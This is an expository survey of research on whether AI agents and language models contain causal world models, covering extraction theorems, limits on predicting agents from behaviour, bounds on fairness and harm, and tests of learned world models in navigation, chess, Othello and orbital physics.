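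Even with a perfect agent, the theorem holds only for almost all environments. Suppose X affects how widely Y varies but not its average, and utility depends only on the average. Then changing X never changes the best decision, so an agent can ignore X without losing utility. An audit based on choices will miss such a variable, although it might matter to someone harmed by an unusually bad outcome.

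Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret under these interventions. Doing well under all of them therefore requires the same information as having a causal model. So if the training data don't show whether X causes Y or Y causes X, no training method can guarantee good performance under all the interventions without some further assumption. An auditor who knows what a system was trained on can sometimes use this to tell which of its causal assumptions the data could not have supported.

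### Agents that pursue many goals

A similar result, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), covers agents that act over many steps in a single environment. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can always see the current one, and each action leads from one state to the next with some fixed probability. An auditor gives the agent goals, each a sequence of sub-goals, and a goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in it. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to a certain depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

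To extract a probability, the auditor gives the agent goals that offer a choice between two incompatible tasks. Suppose we want to know how likely a cold machine is to start at the press of a button. We tell the agent to raise either a red flag or a blue one, and then to try starting the cold machine ten times. The agent succeeds if it raised the red flag and the machine starts at most k times, or if it raised the blue flag and the machine starts more than k times. Because the agent must choose a flag before trying the machine, its choice shows which result it treats as more likely.

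If the machine starts 30% of the time, the chance of at most two starts in ten attempts is 0.38, and the chance of at most three is 0.65. A perfect agent therefore raises the blue flag when k = 2 and the red one when k = 3. We can infer from this switch that the machine starts about three times in ten. More attempts give a more precise estimate, just as a larger sample does.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated probability is at most

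√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability and n is the maximum depth. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is about 0.07. The opening choice counts as one sub-goal and each attempt as two (reaching the cold machine and pressing the button, then getting the required result), so a depth of 101 allows fifty attempts. Even agents that usually fail can reveal a lot if their goals are long enough. With δ = 0.9, the bound is 0.22 at a depth of 101 but 0.02 at a depth of 10,001.

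The bound is loose for rare events. If an action leads to an accident once in a thousand times, the bound for δ = 0.1 and n = 101 is 0.0047, almost five times the accident's probability, so the agent may have learned nothing useful about the accident. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out environments where somebody can die. Both limitations matter to an audit of harm because many serious harms are rare and some are permanent.

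Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, giving some agents longer records so that they could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the error bound gave no guarantee. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals an agent could achieve. Low average regret was therefore enough for the method to work in this small environment.

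The result doesn't extend to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is perfect at goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, and prove that its choices leave each of the probabilities free to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. When only the next step matters, an agent can choose well without learning how likely its actions are to succeed. A system that performs well on one-step decisions may therefore have no world model for an auditor to extract.

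A complete set of transition probabilities also doesn't settle every causal question. Suppose each state records whether a bearing is hot and whether the machine has stopped, and the two often change in the same step. We can use the probabilities to work out how often both happen together after a given action, but not whether the heat stopped the machine or the stoppage caused the heat. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changes in the environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one. An agent could run the factory very well without knowing which of the two events caused a lost day's work.

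### Chance, hidden states and average performance

These proofs assumed an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation, but many AI systems choose partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that agents that choose this way still need a world model to perform well, as long as δ is below 1/2. At 1/2 this type of test no longer works, because an agent can pick between the two tasks by tossing a coin and still achieve half the best possible chance of success.

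Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. In the flag example, "at most three starts in ten" covers many sequences of starts and failures, but the agent need only choose between two particular sequences, such as one successful start and several failures in a row. Suppose a perfect agent prefers a run of three failures to one start, but prefers one start to a run of four failures. Then P ≤ (1 − P)³ and P ≥ (1 − P)⁴, so just two questions put P between 0.28 and 0.32. As the depth n increases, the error with such goals shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n.

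His extension to environments that the agent can't fully observe is less useful in practice than it sounds. The goals refer to hidden states, so the agent may achieve one without knowing it, and someone else has to check whether it has. After the first choice, the best policy can even be to move at random until the required states occur, because the goals set no time limit. If goals could refer only to what the agent observes, the agent might never need to learn the hidden probabilities.

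In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) works with what the agent can observe. He also requires low regret only on average over a set of test goals, which is closer to how researchers measure AI systems. He finds that simple bets reveal little about an agent that can't see the whole state, because a perfect choice to bet for or against an event shows only whether its probability is above or below one half. To estimate the probability itself, the auditor can have the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then vary that chance. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and a perfect agent, the estimate is typically within about 0.05 of the true probability.

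In a fully observed environment, Nayebi's method recovers the effects of interventions, provided that taking an action counts as an intervention. It doesn't generally recover counterfactuals, and he proves that even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities wouldn't be enough to do so. The exception is a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible result.

This limit matters for blame. In the factory example, a dry machine breaks down on 80% of days and an oiled one on 20%. Assuming that nothing else affects both oiling and breakdowns, the probability that oil would have saved a dry machine that broke down could be anything from 75% to 100%. If it is 100%, oil would save every machine that breaks down dry, so the 20% that break down when oiled must be machines that would have kept running without oil. An auditor who had extracted the agent's entire causal graph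 and every probability in it still couldn't tell which figure the agent assumes.

### A model in the choices or in the network

The theorems prove only that a capable agent's choices carry the same information as a causal model. As Levine notes, they leave open how the system represents the model, or whether it does so at all. For example, the agent could be a huge lookup table that lists the best decision for every mixture of interventions. An auditor could work out the figure of 80% from the table, although no entry contains it and nothing in the table calculates it. Richens and colleagues likewise caution that their proof doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan.

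Inferring a system's causal model from its choices requires no access to the network, so an outside auditor can do it for a company's private system. The same procedure works for any architecture. But it can underestimate what a system has learned. An agent with an accurate world model but poor planning will choose badly, and an auditor will then learn little about the world model from those choices. Internal activations might reveal the knowledge that the agent failed to use.

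What we assume about the agent also determines whose model the auditor recovers. The main theorem of Richens and colleagues gives the true probabilities of the environment, because it assumes that the agent performs well in it. An auditor of causal assumptions usually wants the system's own model, mistakes included. Richens and colleagues show that the same algorithm recovers this model if we assume instead that the agent chooses almost optimally according to it. We then have to take for granted that the agent has such a model, but the method becomes much more useful for finding errors, since the auditor can compare the recovered probabilities with the facts. If the agent acts as if dry machines break down on 80% of days and the factory's tests show 40%, the auditor has found a false assumption.

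### Predicting choices in a new setting

Nobody can observe a deployed system under every mixture of interventions. An auditor more often has records of what a system did in one environment and wants to know what it would do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an auditor can infer from such records, under assumptions that make the auditor's task easier. They assume that the AI has a structural causal model and always picks the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. They also assume that the AI is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts what follows from each decision in the original environment.

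Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Let Z be 1 for patients whose blood pressure is at a certain level, and 0 for the rest. Patients fall into five equally common types, which differ in ways nobody observes. The hospital plans to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at Z = 1. They describe two models the AI might have. The table shows which treatments would cure each type of patient.

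| Patient type | Usual Z | Cured by, at usual Z (both models) | Cured by, if Z is fixed at 1 (first model) | Cured by, if Z is fixed at 1 (second model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 only | 1 only | 1 only |
| 2 | 0 | 1 only | neither | 0 only |
| 3 | 0 | 0 only | 1 only | 0 only |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | 1 only | 0 only |

In ordinary use, the two models make the same predictions for every patient. Both predict that treatment 0 cures 40% and treatment 1 cures 60%, so an AI with either model prescribes treatment 1. Once the second drug fixes blood pressure at Z = 1, the first model predicts recovery rates of 20% for treatment 0 and 80% for treatment 1, while the second predicts 80% for treatment 0 and 40% for treatment 1. An AI with the second model would then switch to treatment 0, and the hospital could not have predicted this from the AI's earlier behaviour.

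We can separate the patients by their value of Z to see how much the records establish. In 40% of them Z is already 1, so the second drug changes nothing. Treatment 1 cures all of these patients (0.4 of the whole population) and treatment 0 cures half (0.2). For the other 60%, the records don't show what would happen at Z = 1, and the AI's model might predict anything from no recoveries to recovery in every patient. The predicted rate therefore lies between 0.4 and 1 for treatment 1, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0. The difference between them could be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.8. An auditor who knew nothing would have to allow −1 to +1, so the records narrow the range, but not enough to rule out either treatment.

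In an example of this kind, the auditor can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's advantage among patients who already have Z = 1, measured as a share of all patients, is larger than the share of patients without Z = 1. Here the advantage is 0.2 and the share without Z = 1 is 0.6, so the auditor cannot rule out either treatment. Behaviour is therefore a good guide to what a system will do in a new setting when the conditions of that setting were already common in the old one. This is a reason to be uneasy about tests of AI systems in unusual emergencies, because few ordinary cases share their conditions.

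Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, and not what, we cannot rule out any decision, however much of its behaviour we have observed. The results also get weaker if we relax the generous assumptions. If the AI's predictions of observed events may be off by up to 0.1, the lower limit on treatment 1's advantage falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. If the AI pursues its own notion of health, and we know only that at least 90% of the patients who are healthy by the hospital's measure are also healthy by the AI's, the limit is −0.64. If we know of no connection between the two measures, the limit is −1.

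### Evidence that narrows the range

An auditor can learn more with records from several environments, especially experiments that fixed some of the relevant variables. Bellot and colleagues show how to combine these records and prove that doing so gives tighter bounds than using one environment. In the medical example, a single trial with everyone's blood pressure fixed at Z = 1 would settle the question, as long as the AI's predictions were also accurate in that trial.

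It also helps to know who the new patients are. Suppose the hospital moves the AI to an older population, in which Z is 1 for 90% of patients rather than 40%, and gives it data on their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues calculate that treatment 1's advantage in the AI's model must then be at least −0.55. This is tighter than the previous bound of −1, but it still leaves both treatments possible.

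Knowing the causal graph can help far more. Suppose we know that the AI assumes no hidden common cause of blood pressure and recovery. Patients who already have Z = 1 would then show what happens when a drug sets Z to 1. Treatment 0 cures half of these patients and treatment 1 cures them all, so the AI must prefer treatment 1. This assumption rules out both models in the table, because each has a hidden patient type that affects both blood pressure and recovery. Bellot and colleagues use a weaker version, which applies the assumption only among patients who share some other observed characteristic, and it also narrows the range. But an auditor can't get this knowledge from the records of behaviour. It has to come from how somebody built or trained the system, from further experiments, or from inside the network.

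### What the system takes to be fair or harmful

Judgments of fairness and harm depend on counterfactuals, and behaviour constrains these even less. By one standard, a decision is fair if it would have worked out equally well for the same person had she belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues define an AI's fairness gap as the difference in expected utility, according to the AI's own model, between that imagined case and the real one. The gap is zero if the decision is fair according to that model.

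Suppose 70% of the women who receive a certain treatment recover. There is no record of how many of them would have recovered had they been men, so the AI's model could put the figure anywhere from 0% to 100%. The fairness gap could then be anything from −0.7 to +0.3. Bellot and colleagues prove that this range always has a width of 1 and includes zero. So an auditor who has only the behaviour of a grounded AI can never show that the AI's model implies its decisions are unfair by this standard, or that they are even nearly fair.

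(Changing "female" to "male" on a patient's form and running the system again is a different test. It shows whether the decision depends on that entry, while the fairness gap keeps the decision the same and compares how well it would turn out.)

The position is somewhat better for harm. Bellot and colleagues use the comparative definition, with a default action and an outcome that is either good or bad. On this definition, the expected harm of an act is the probability that a person would have a good outcome under the default but a bad one under the act. Let p₀ be the chance of a good outcome under the default, and p₁ the chance under the act. A person can lose out only if she would do well under the default and badly under the act, so the harm can't be more than p₀ or more than 1 − p₁. And if more people do well under the default than under the act, at least the difference must lose out.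 Therefore

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ harm ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

(At least one version of the paper prints a different formula for these bounds, which doesn't follow from its definition of harm.)

In the earlier example of two treatments, half of patients recover untreated and 80% recover with either treatment. The formula puts the share of patients harmed between 0 and 0.2. Treatment A, which kills nobody, is at the bottom of that range, and treatment B, which kills 20 of every 100 patients, is at the top. An AI that chose to treat these patients might assume either level of harm, and its record of recoveries would look the same.

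The bounds are more informative in other cases. If 80% of patients would recover untreated and only 50% recover with treatment, the harm is between 0.3 and 0.5, so an AI with accurate predictions can't regard the treatment as harmless. If 99% recover with treatment, the harm is at most 0.01. The difficult cases are treatments that have many bad outcomes but still do better on average than the default, which are common in ordinary medicine.

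Observing more choices of the kind that the extraction theorems use would not narrow the harm's possible range of 0 to 0.2. Those choices can reveal p₀ and p₁ exactly, but the bounds already take both as known. Knowing more about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose a blood test divides them into two equal groups, and without treatment everyone in the first group recovers and nobody in the second does. If treatment leaves the first group's recovery rate at 100% and raises the second's to 60%, it harms nobody, as with A. If it lowers the first group's rate to 60% and raises the second's to 100%, the harm is 0.2, as with B. The overall recovery rate with treatment is 80% in both cases. An AI whose model correctly predicts recovery in each group, with and without treatment, must therefore have the correct value for the harm.

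Choices could also reveal more if the agent cared about harm in itself. An agent that maximises recoveries scores A and B equally, so its choices can't show which one it assumes. An agent that instead subtracts half the expected harm from the recovery rate would score A at 0.8 and B at 0.7. The auditor could offer this agent an alternative treatment, stipulate that it harms nobody, and vary its recovery rate. The agent would switch at 0.8 if it assumed that the original treatment works like A, and at 0.7 if it assumed that it works like B. To interpret the result, though, the auditor would have to know how heavily the agent weighs harm. Otherwise, a switch at 0.75 could mean that the agent assumes a harm of 0.1 and weighs it at one half, or that it assumes a harm of 0.2 and weighs it at one quarter.

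## Do learned world models follow the true rules where those are known?

Researchers know the correct answers for games, street maps and simple physics, but not for an audit of a real accident. They can check a network's model against the rules of chess, a city's actual streets, or Newton's law for the sun's pull on a planet. They can also use these settings to test the audit methods. A method is too lenient if it passes a network that makes illegal moves, and too harsh if it fails a program built on the correct rules.

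The question about Kate requires a current state and rules for how each action changes it. Chess has both, though it is very different from deciding who is to blame for a breakdown.

### Same position, same options

The obvious test, whether the network's next move is legal, can prove little. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of Connect 4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

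Their own tests build on the Myhill–Nerode theorem of the 1950s, which covers systems with a finite number of states where each move leads to one definite next state. If two states of such a system really differ, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other, though it may be a long sequence. This suggests two tests:

- **Compression.** After two histories that lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations. In version (a) of the factory, for example, the machine is in the same condition whether Janet or Kate oiled it, so a system that assumes version (a) should make the same predictions about the machine in both cases.
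- **Distinction.** For two histories that lead to different states, the researcher lists the shortest continuations that are legal after the first history but not the second. Recall is the share of these that the network also allows after the first but not the second. Precision is the share of the network's own distinctions that agree with the rules.

The network counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a threshold, usually 1%.

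Vafa and colleagues generated turn-by-turn routes across Manhattan, a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. One network learned from shortest paths and another from random walks. A third, trained on slightly perturbed shortest paths, did about as badly as the first. To see whether the networks could recover from detours, they also made a simple intervention on the routes, replacing some of the network's turns with other legal turns chosen at random.

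| | Trained on shortest paths | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes with no detours | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes with 1% of turns replaced | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes with 10% replaced | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes with 75% replaced | 0.00 | 0.74 |

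Of the first network's routes between new pairs of points, 97% were the shortest possible. But when detours replaced one turn in ten, it almost never reached the destination using real streets, although a valid route always remained.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a new one only when a route required it. The map from the random-walk network still included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. This produced a map much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the flaws in the network's map.

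A model can also do well on these tests. Vafa and colleagues compared two existing networks for the board game Othello, both of which nearly always made legal moves. The network trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 for compression, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When detours replaced a tenth of the moves, 97% of the first network's games stayed legal, compared with 5% of the second's.

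They then gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. Here the state is the set of seating arrangements that the clues still permit. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but it scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. In one example, two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, and GPT-4 accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. Across the eight models, compression ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. (The paper's text gives a maximum below 0.40, which doesn't match its own table.)

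### How much a low score proves

The compression test is strict because a pair of histories fails if the network treats even one sampled continuation differently between them. Vafa and colleagues drew 30 samples in the navigation test. If conflicts are independent, a 2.3% chance of conflict per sample is enough to fail half the pairs. For the puzzles they tried five statements per state, so GPT-4 could have been consistent on 73% of statements and still scored 0.21. This strictness is reasonable for testing whether a system is coherent, since one contradiction shows that it isn't, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how often the system contradicts itself.

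Another difficulty is the threshold, which Balogh and Jelasity (2026) call ad hoc in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. A continuation can count as a conflict because its probability is 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after another. The tests also require the network to allow every legal continuation. A network trained on shortest paths has no examples of drivers going round the block, so it may give such a turn a tiny probability even if it has learned that the street exists. Training on championship games likewise gives a network little reason to distinguish illegal moves from terrible ones. Some of the low scores may therefore come from the network's preferences among legal continuations rather than from a failure to learn the rules.

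The detours help to separate the network's errors from effects of the test. A preference for short routes can't explain why a network sends a driver down a street that doesn't exist, so that error comes from the network. The exact compression score, however, depends partly on the test.

Most judgments about harm don't have a finite list of states or a rule for legal continuations. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) adapts the idea to open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer. By its criterion, a model should give each answer the same likelihood whenever the underlying intent is the same. An auditor could apply a similar test to two descriptions of an accident, but would first have to decide that they describe the same accident. Even a change in the order of events might suggest something different about who knew what.

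### Searching for an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity avoid the threshold by testing only for soundness, which means that the network's next move is legal after any legal sequence of moves. They trained 24 networks on lists of chess moves. Those with the largest training sets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games.

They then had each network play Black against an adversary that made only legal moves. The strongest adversary calculated, for each move it could make, how likely the network was to give each possible reply. It picked the move that made some illegal reply most probable, and it won if the network ever made an illegal move. Each network faced this adversary from 1,000 openings taken from its own training data.

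None of the 24 networks was sound. The adversary succeeded 97% of the time against a network trained on 10 million random games, compared with 67% for an opponent that moved at random and 17% for one that played the moves to which the network gave the highest probability. Balogh and Jelasity also tried a harsher kind of detour from Vafa and colleagues' work, in which White always makes the legal move to which the network gives the lowest probability. This succeeded in only 52% of games, so a network can withstand many detours and still have large gaps in the rules it has learned.

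A network trained on 16 million human games seemed much sturdier: the strongest adversary succeeded slightly less than 40% of the time. But its success rate rose to 67% when games began with 20 random moves, and to 86% with 60. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to networks trained on sensible play steering games towards familiar positions, where they seldom have to apply the rules to anything new. Serious accidents often involve unfamiliar situations, so a good record on routine cases may be misleading in the same way.

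More training data reliably made the networks harder to defeat. But many networks suddenly became unreliable once a game went past 150 moves, the maximum length of games in the training data. The way pieces move doesn't change at that point, so these networks' predictions must have depended on the length of the game.

One illegal move proves that a network is unsound, but a search can miss illegal moves that the network would make. The adversary also needs the network's probabilities, which a company might not share with an outside auditor. And an illegal move doesn't show whether the network lost track of a piece or misapplied a rule. Balogh and Jelasity found some evidence against a lost piece, since a probe of the network's activations often gave a board on which the move was plainly illegal. That evidence is weak if the network doesn't use the information the probe reads.

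### From predicting orbits to explaining them

The navigation and chess tests examine a network at the job it was trained for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead look at how it learns a new one. Anyone who learns from a few examples has to fill in the gaps, and a learner's tendency to fill them in one way and not another is its inductive bias. A network that has learned the rules of Othello should find it natural to treat two routes to the same board alike, even in a task it has never seen. The inductive-bias probe tests this in five steps:

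1. Choose a world model to test for, and work out the state that each input leads to. In Othello the state is the board.
2. Invent a task whose answer depends only on the state, for instance by labelling each board 0 or 1 at random. Draw 100 examples.
3. Train a copy of the network on those examples.
4. Record the copy's answers for other inputs.
5. Repeat with 100 such tasks, and check whether inputs with the same state tend to get the same answer and inputs with different states tend to get different ones.

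If the answers are continuous quantities, the researcher compares the network with an "oracle", a simple learner that has access to the true state.

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to a transformer they had trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. But in new tasks it showed little tendency to use the state defined by Newton's mechanics, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

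They then trained the network further to predict the force on a planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between planet and sun. To find the law implied by the network's predictions, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of simulated solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one sample the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and in another to cos(cos(e^m₂)). Neither expression contains the distance, and both always lie between 0.54 and 1. Even a crude oracle, which was given the true state and averaged the two most similar examples, made predictions from which the search found Newton's law in all five samples.

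The oracle's success shows that the task was feasible, and the network clearly predicted forces poorly. The evidence is weaker for Vafa and colleagues' claim that the network "constructs different laws for each sample". Symbolic regression returns some formula even when no simple law fits, so it could easily return a different one for each sample if the predictions are badly scattered.

In Othello, the set of legal moves better explained what the networks had learned. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This makes sense because they had learned to predict moves, and two boards with the same legal moves call for much the same prediction. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed.

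However, the probe misses some useful knowledge. When a transformer was trained on Othello games, its overall score for telling boards apart fell from 0.84 to 0.62, and its score for treating identical boards alike stayed at about 0.70. But the same training raised its accuracy on a new task, identifying which player has more pieces on the board, from 75% to 96%. Vafa and colleagues do report that higher scores go with better performance on new tasks, but they base this on only five types of trained network.

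### Who was to blame for the wrong law of gravity?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of the failure with orbits to how Vafa and colleagues presented the data to their network. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that the 3,500th lay next to the 3,501st. It had to learn the layout of space from scratch and only partly succeeded. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions off the trained network's representations of these symbols, R² was 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Gravity depends on distance, which the network can't calculate without accurate positions.

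Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to its training inputs so that it would learn to tolerate its own small errors. When it could use a long record of past positions, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, but when they restricted it to the last few positions, it developed an internal representation of gravitational force. Their data were simpler than those of Vafa and colleagues, with a single planet and a fixed pull from the sun, so they haven't shown that the same changes would lead a model to learn how force depends on mass.

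The ellipse-fitting network is hard to audit because it models undisturbed orbits coherently and accurately but would fail a probe for Newton's state. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only test for a world model that somebody has already proposed. An intervention would distinguish the network from a force-based model. If a collision knocked the planet off course, the old ellipse would no longer apply, while a force-based model could continue predicting from the planet's new position and velocity.

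### Newer and larger models

Increasing size alone has had mixed results. In the seating puzzles, the larger of two Llama 3 models scored 0.57 for distinction recall and the smaller scored 0.23, but their compression scores were closer, at 0.25 and 0.18. Between two Qwen 1.5 models, the larger did much better at compression and slightly worse at distinction. Liu and colleagues found that using more numbers to represent each coordinate barely improved the network's representation of space, whereas dividing space into fewer bins improved it greatly.

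General language models have an advantage over a network trained only on coordinates because their training text includes Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the remaining times. Most of the answers were poor. But the prompt labeled the numbers "outcomes" and never mentioned force, so the models had to infer which physical quantity they were predicting. The experiment therefore tests whether a model recognizes that a law applies, and a model could fail even if it had learned the law.

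*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) compared 517 people with five leading reasoning models on small grid worlds whose rules they had to discover by acting. They then had to act in altered versions of those worlds. People did better in every world and on every type of task, and spent a larger share of their actions resetting the world. The models' scores varied with the wording of the prompt, but a large gap remained with every wording tried.

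All these language models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so their scores can't support claims about current systems. But an auditor of a newer model still has to test for consistency separately, because GPT-4 scored perfectly on complete puzzles and yet contradicted itself on incomplete ones.

### Would an explicit causal part be easier to audit?

If the causal model is hard to find in an ordinary network, one could instead build a system with a causal graph that anyone can read. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) studies such a system in simulated worlds of 10 or 20 variables, where the true graph is known. An agent predicts the outcome of each available action and rejects any action it predicts to be unsafe. The predictor has a small network for each variable, and the arrows in the graph determine which other variables that network can use. An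 action on a variable overrides that variable's network, just as do(X = x) replaces the equation for X.

The table gives results for the 10-variable worlds. An excess-violation score of 0 means the agent was as safe as one with the true equations, and a score of 1 means it was only as safe as one that assumes actions change nothing.

| Predictor | Average number of wrong arrows | Excess safety violations |
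|---|---|---|
| Causal, using the observed variables | 0 | 0.25 |
| Causal, using variables it learned for itself | 7.9 | 0.68 |
| Causal, using learned variables, with no penalty on arrows and with counterfactual training data | 76.8 | 0.20 |
| Best predictor without a causal graph | none to count | 0.31 |

With the observed variables, the system recovered the true graph in all 15 runs. It was safer than the best ordinary predictor on single actions, but that difference could be due to chance. The advantage was clearer for pairs of actions that were not in any predictor's training data (0.18 against 0.28). Even when given the correct graph, the agent was far from perfect, partly because it still had to learn the equations from noisy data.

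The system did badly when it had to learn its own variables. An instruction to set the third observed variable changed the third learned variable, which may not stand for the same thing. Kori and Russo explain why a learned variable's position doesn't determine what it stands for. Two models of a table with a red block and a blue block can store the blocks in opposite slots and still make identical predictions, as long as the slots that each action affects are also swapped. An auditor who reads a learned graph therefore needs to know what its variables stand for.

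The arrows alone can be misleading. The predictor in the third row of the table kept nearly every possible arrow, so its graph implies that almost everything affects almost everything else, yet its agent was the safest in the table. An arrow only means that an influence is possible, and the small networks may set that influence close to zero.

An earlier version of the same study shows how easily researchers can fail to check a learned graph, even when it is readable. It reported that the model had learned a precise causal graph and committed 36 times fewer safety violations than a transformer. When Madapathi ran the code again, the model had learned an empty graph in every run. The original results already contained evidence of this. The usual score for a learned graph counts the arrows that must be changed to correct it, and the score was 8 in a world with exactly 8 arrows, as it would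 be for an empty graph. The training process had penalised arrows so heavily that none remained.

The safety test missed the problem because each action set either the safety variable or the goal variable directly, so a predictor could pass without knowing how one variable affects another. The unsafe actions also used values beyond the range in the training data, which the transformer handled badly. With values inside that range, its violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%, and Madapathi withdrew the claim. Anyone who inspected the graph could have seen that it was blank and that the network had learned no causal structure.

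Language agents also have to use the graph. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) studies agents that coordinate several tools, such as a shop's payment and delivery systems. Past records can mislead these agents if a hidden factor affected both the action taken and what happened next. In a simulation, a predictor trained only on records had a squared error of 0.04 when there were no such hidden factors and 16.3 when their influence was strong. The error of a predictor with the true causal structure stayed near 0.04.

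The paper's own system, CausalCompose, looks for arrows by checking whether a change in one tool is repeatedly followed by a response in another. It provably finds every true arrow with high probability after enough trials. With ten true arrows and a one-in-four chance that a trial reveals the arrow it tests, 22 trials per arrow are enough to find all ten with 95% confidence. But the proof doesn't rule out false arrows, and the formal rule keeps an arrow after a single positive trial.

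On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, agents succeeded 49.6% of the time with CausalCompose, 42.5% with the true causal graph, and 37.3% with a predictor based on past sequences. With so few tasks, gaps of a few points could be due to chance, and Song and Cai advise against treating the results as precise rankings. Still, having the true graph didn't guarantee good decisions. In a separate test on customer-service tasks, the success rate of agents with the true graph rose from 45% to 75% when the researchers highlighted the current goal. The graph hadn't changed, so an auditor who inspected only the graph would have found nothing wrong with the agents that failed more than half the time.

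## Can language models predict the effects of interventions?

Language models learn mostly from text, and much of it states what causes what. In 2023, researchers disagreed about what this means when a model answers a causal question correctly. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues had tested OpenAI's GPT models on several causal tasks and reported strong results, including 92% accuracy on what-if questions. According to a summary in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the models could also infer causal relations from variable names alone, and did so better than traditional statistical methods. The what-if test was simple, as *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) points out. Each item typically gave a single premise, and the model had to say what would have happened without it.

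*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) offers a less flattering explanation for such results, which is that language models repeat causal claims from their training text. For example, a scientist can establish that air gets colder with altitude by taking measurements at many heights, but a language model can learn it from Wikipedia, where somebody has already written down the conclusion. By the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, observations alone almost never determine what an intervention would do. Zečević and colleagues argue that a model trained on text can still learn about interventions because some of the text consists of causal conclusions, so a model that learns only which words go together will also learn which causal claims people make. They call such models "causal parrots". These models will also repeat false claims, which would explain why they get some causal questions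 right and others wrong.

This account explains how a model could answer correctly without working anything out. Zečević and colleagues present it as a conjecture, and it doesn't show that every correct answer comes about this way. They also grant that a system counts as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right answer about the intervention, wherever it got that answer. But an auditor needs to know where the answer came from, because some answers, such as how much oil the machine in Janet's factory needs, aren't in any encyclopedia.

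### Two benchmarks with invented problems

To separate reasoning from recall, researchers need questions whose answers nobody has written down. Zhijing Jin and colleagues built two benchmarks of this kind in 2023, CLadder and Corr2Cause. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes CLadder as a set of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions. To create each one, a program picks a causal graph and a question from one of Pearl's three levels, calculates the answer, and uses templates to put the problem into words.

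Here is an item of the same type, with invented numbers. A machine's age affects whether workers oil it, and both age and oiling affect whether it breaks down. Half the machines are old. Workers oil 80% of the old machines and 20% of the new ones. Does oiling a machine make a breakdown more likely?

| Share that break down | Not oiled | Oiled |
|---|---|---|
| Old machines | 80% | 60% |
| New machines | 20% | 10% |

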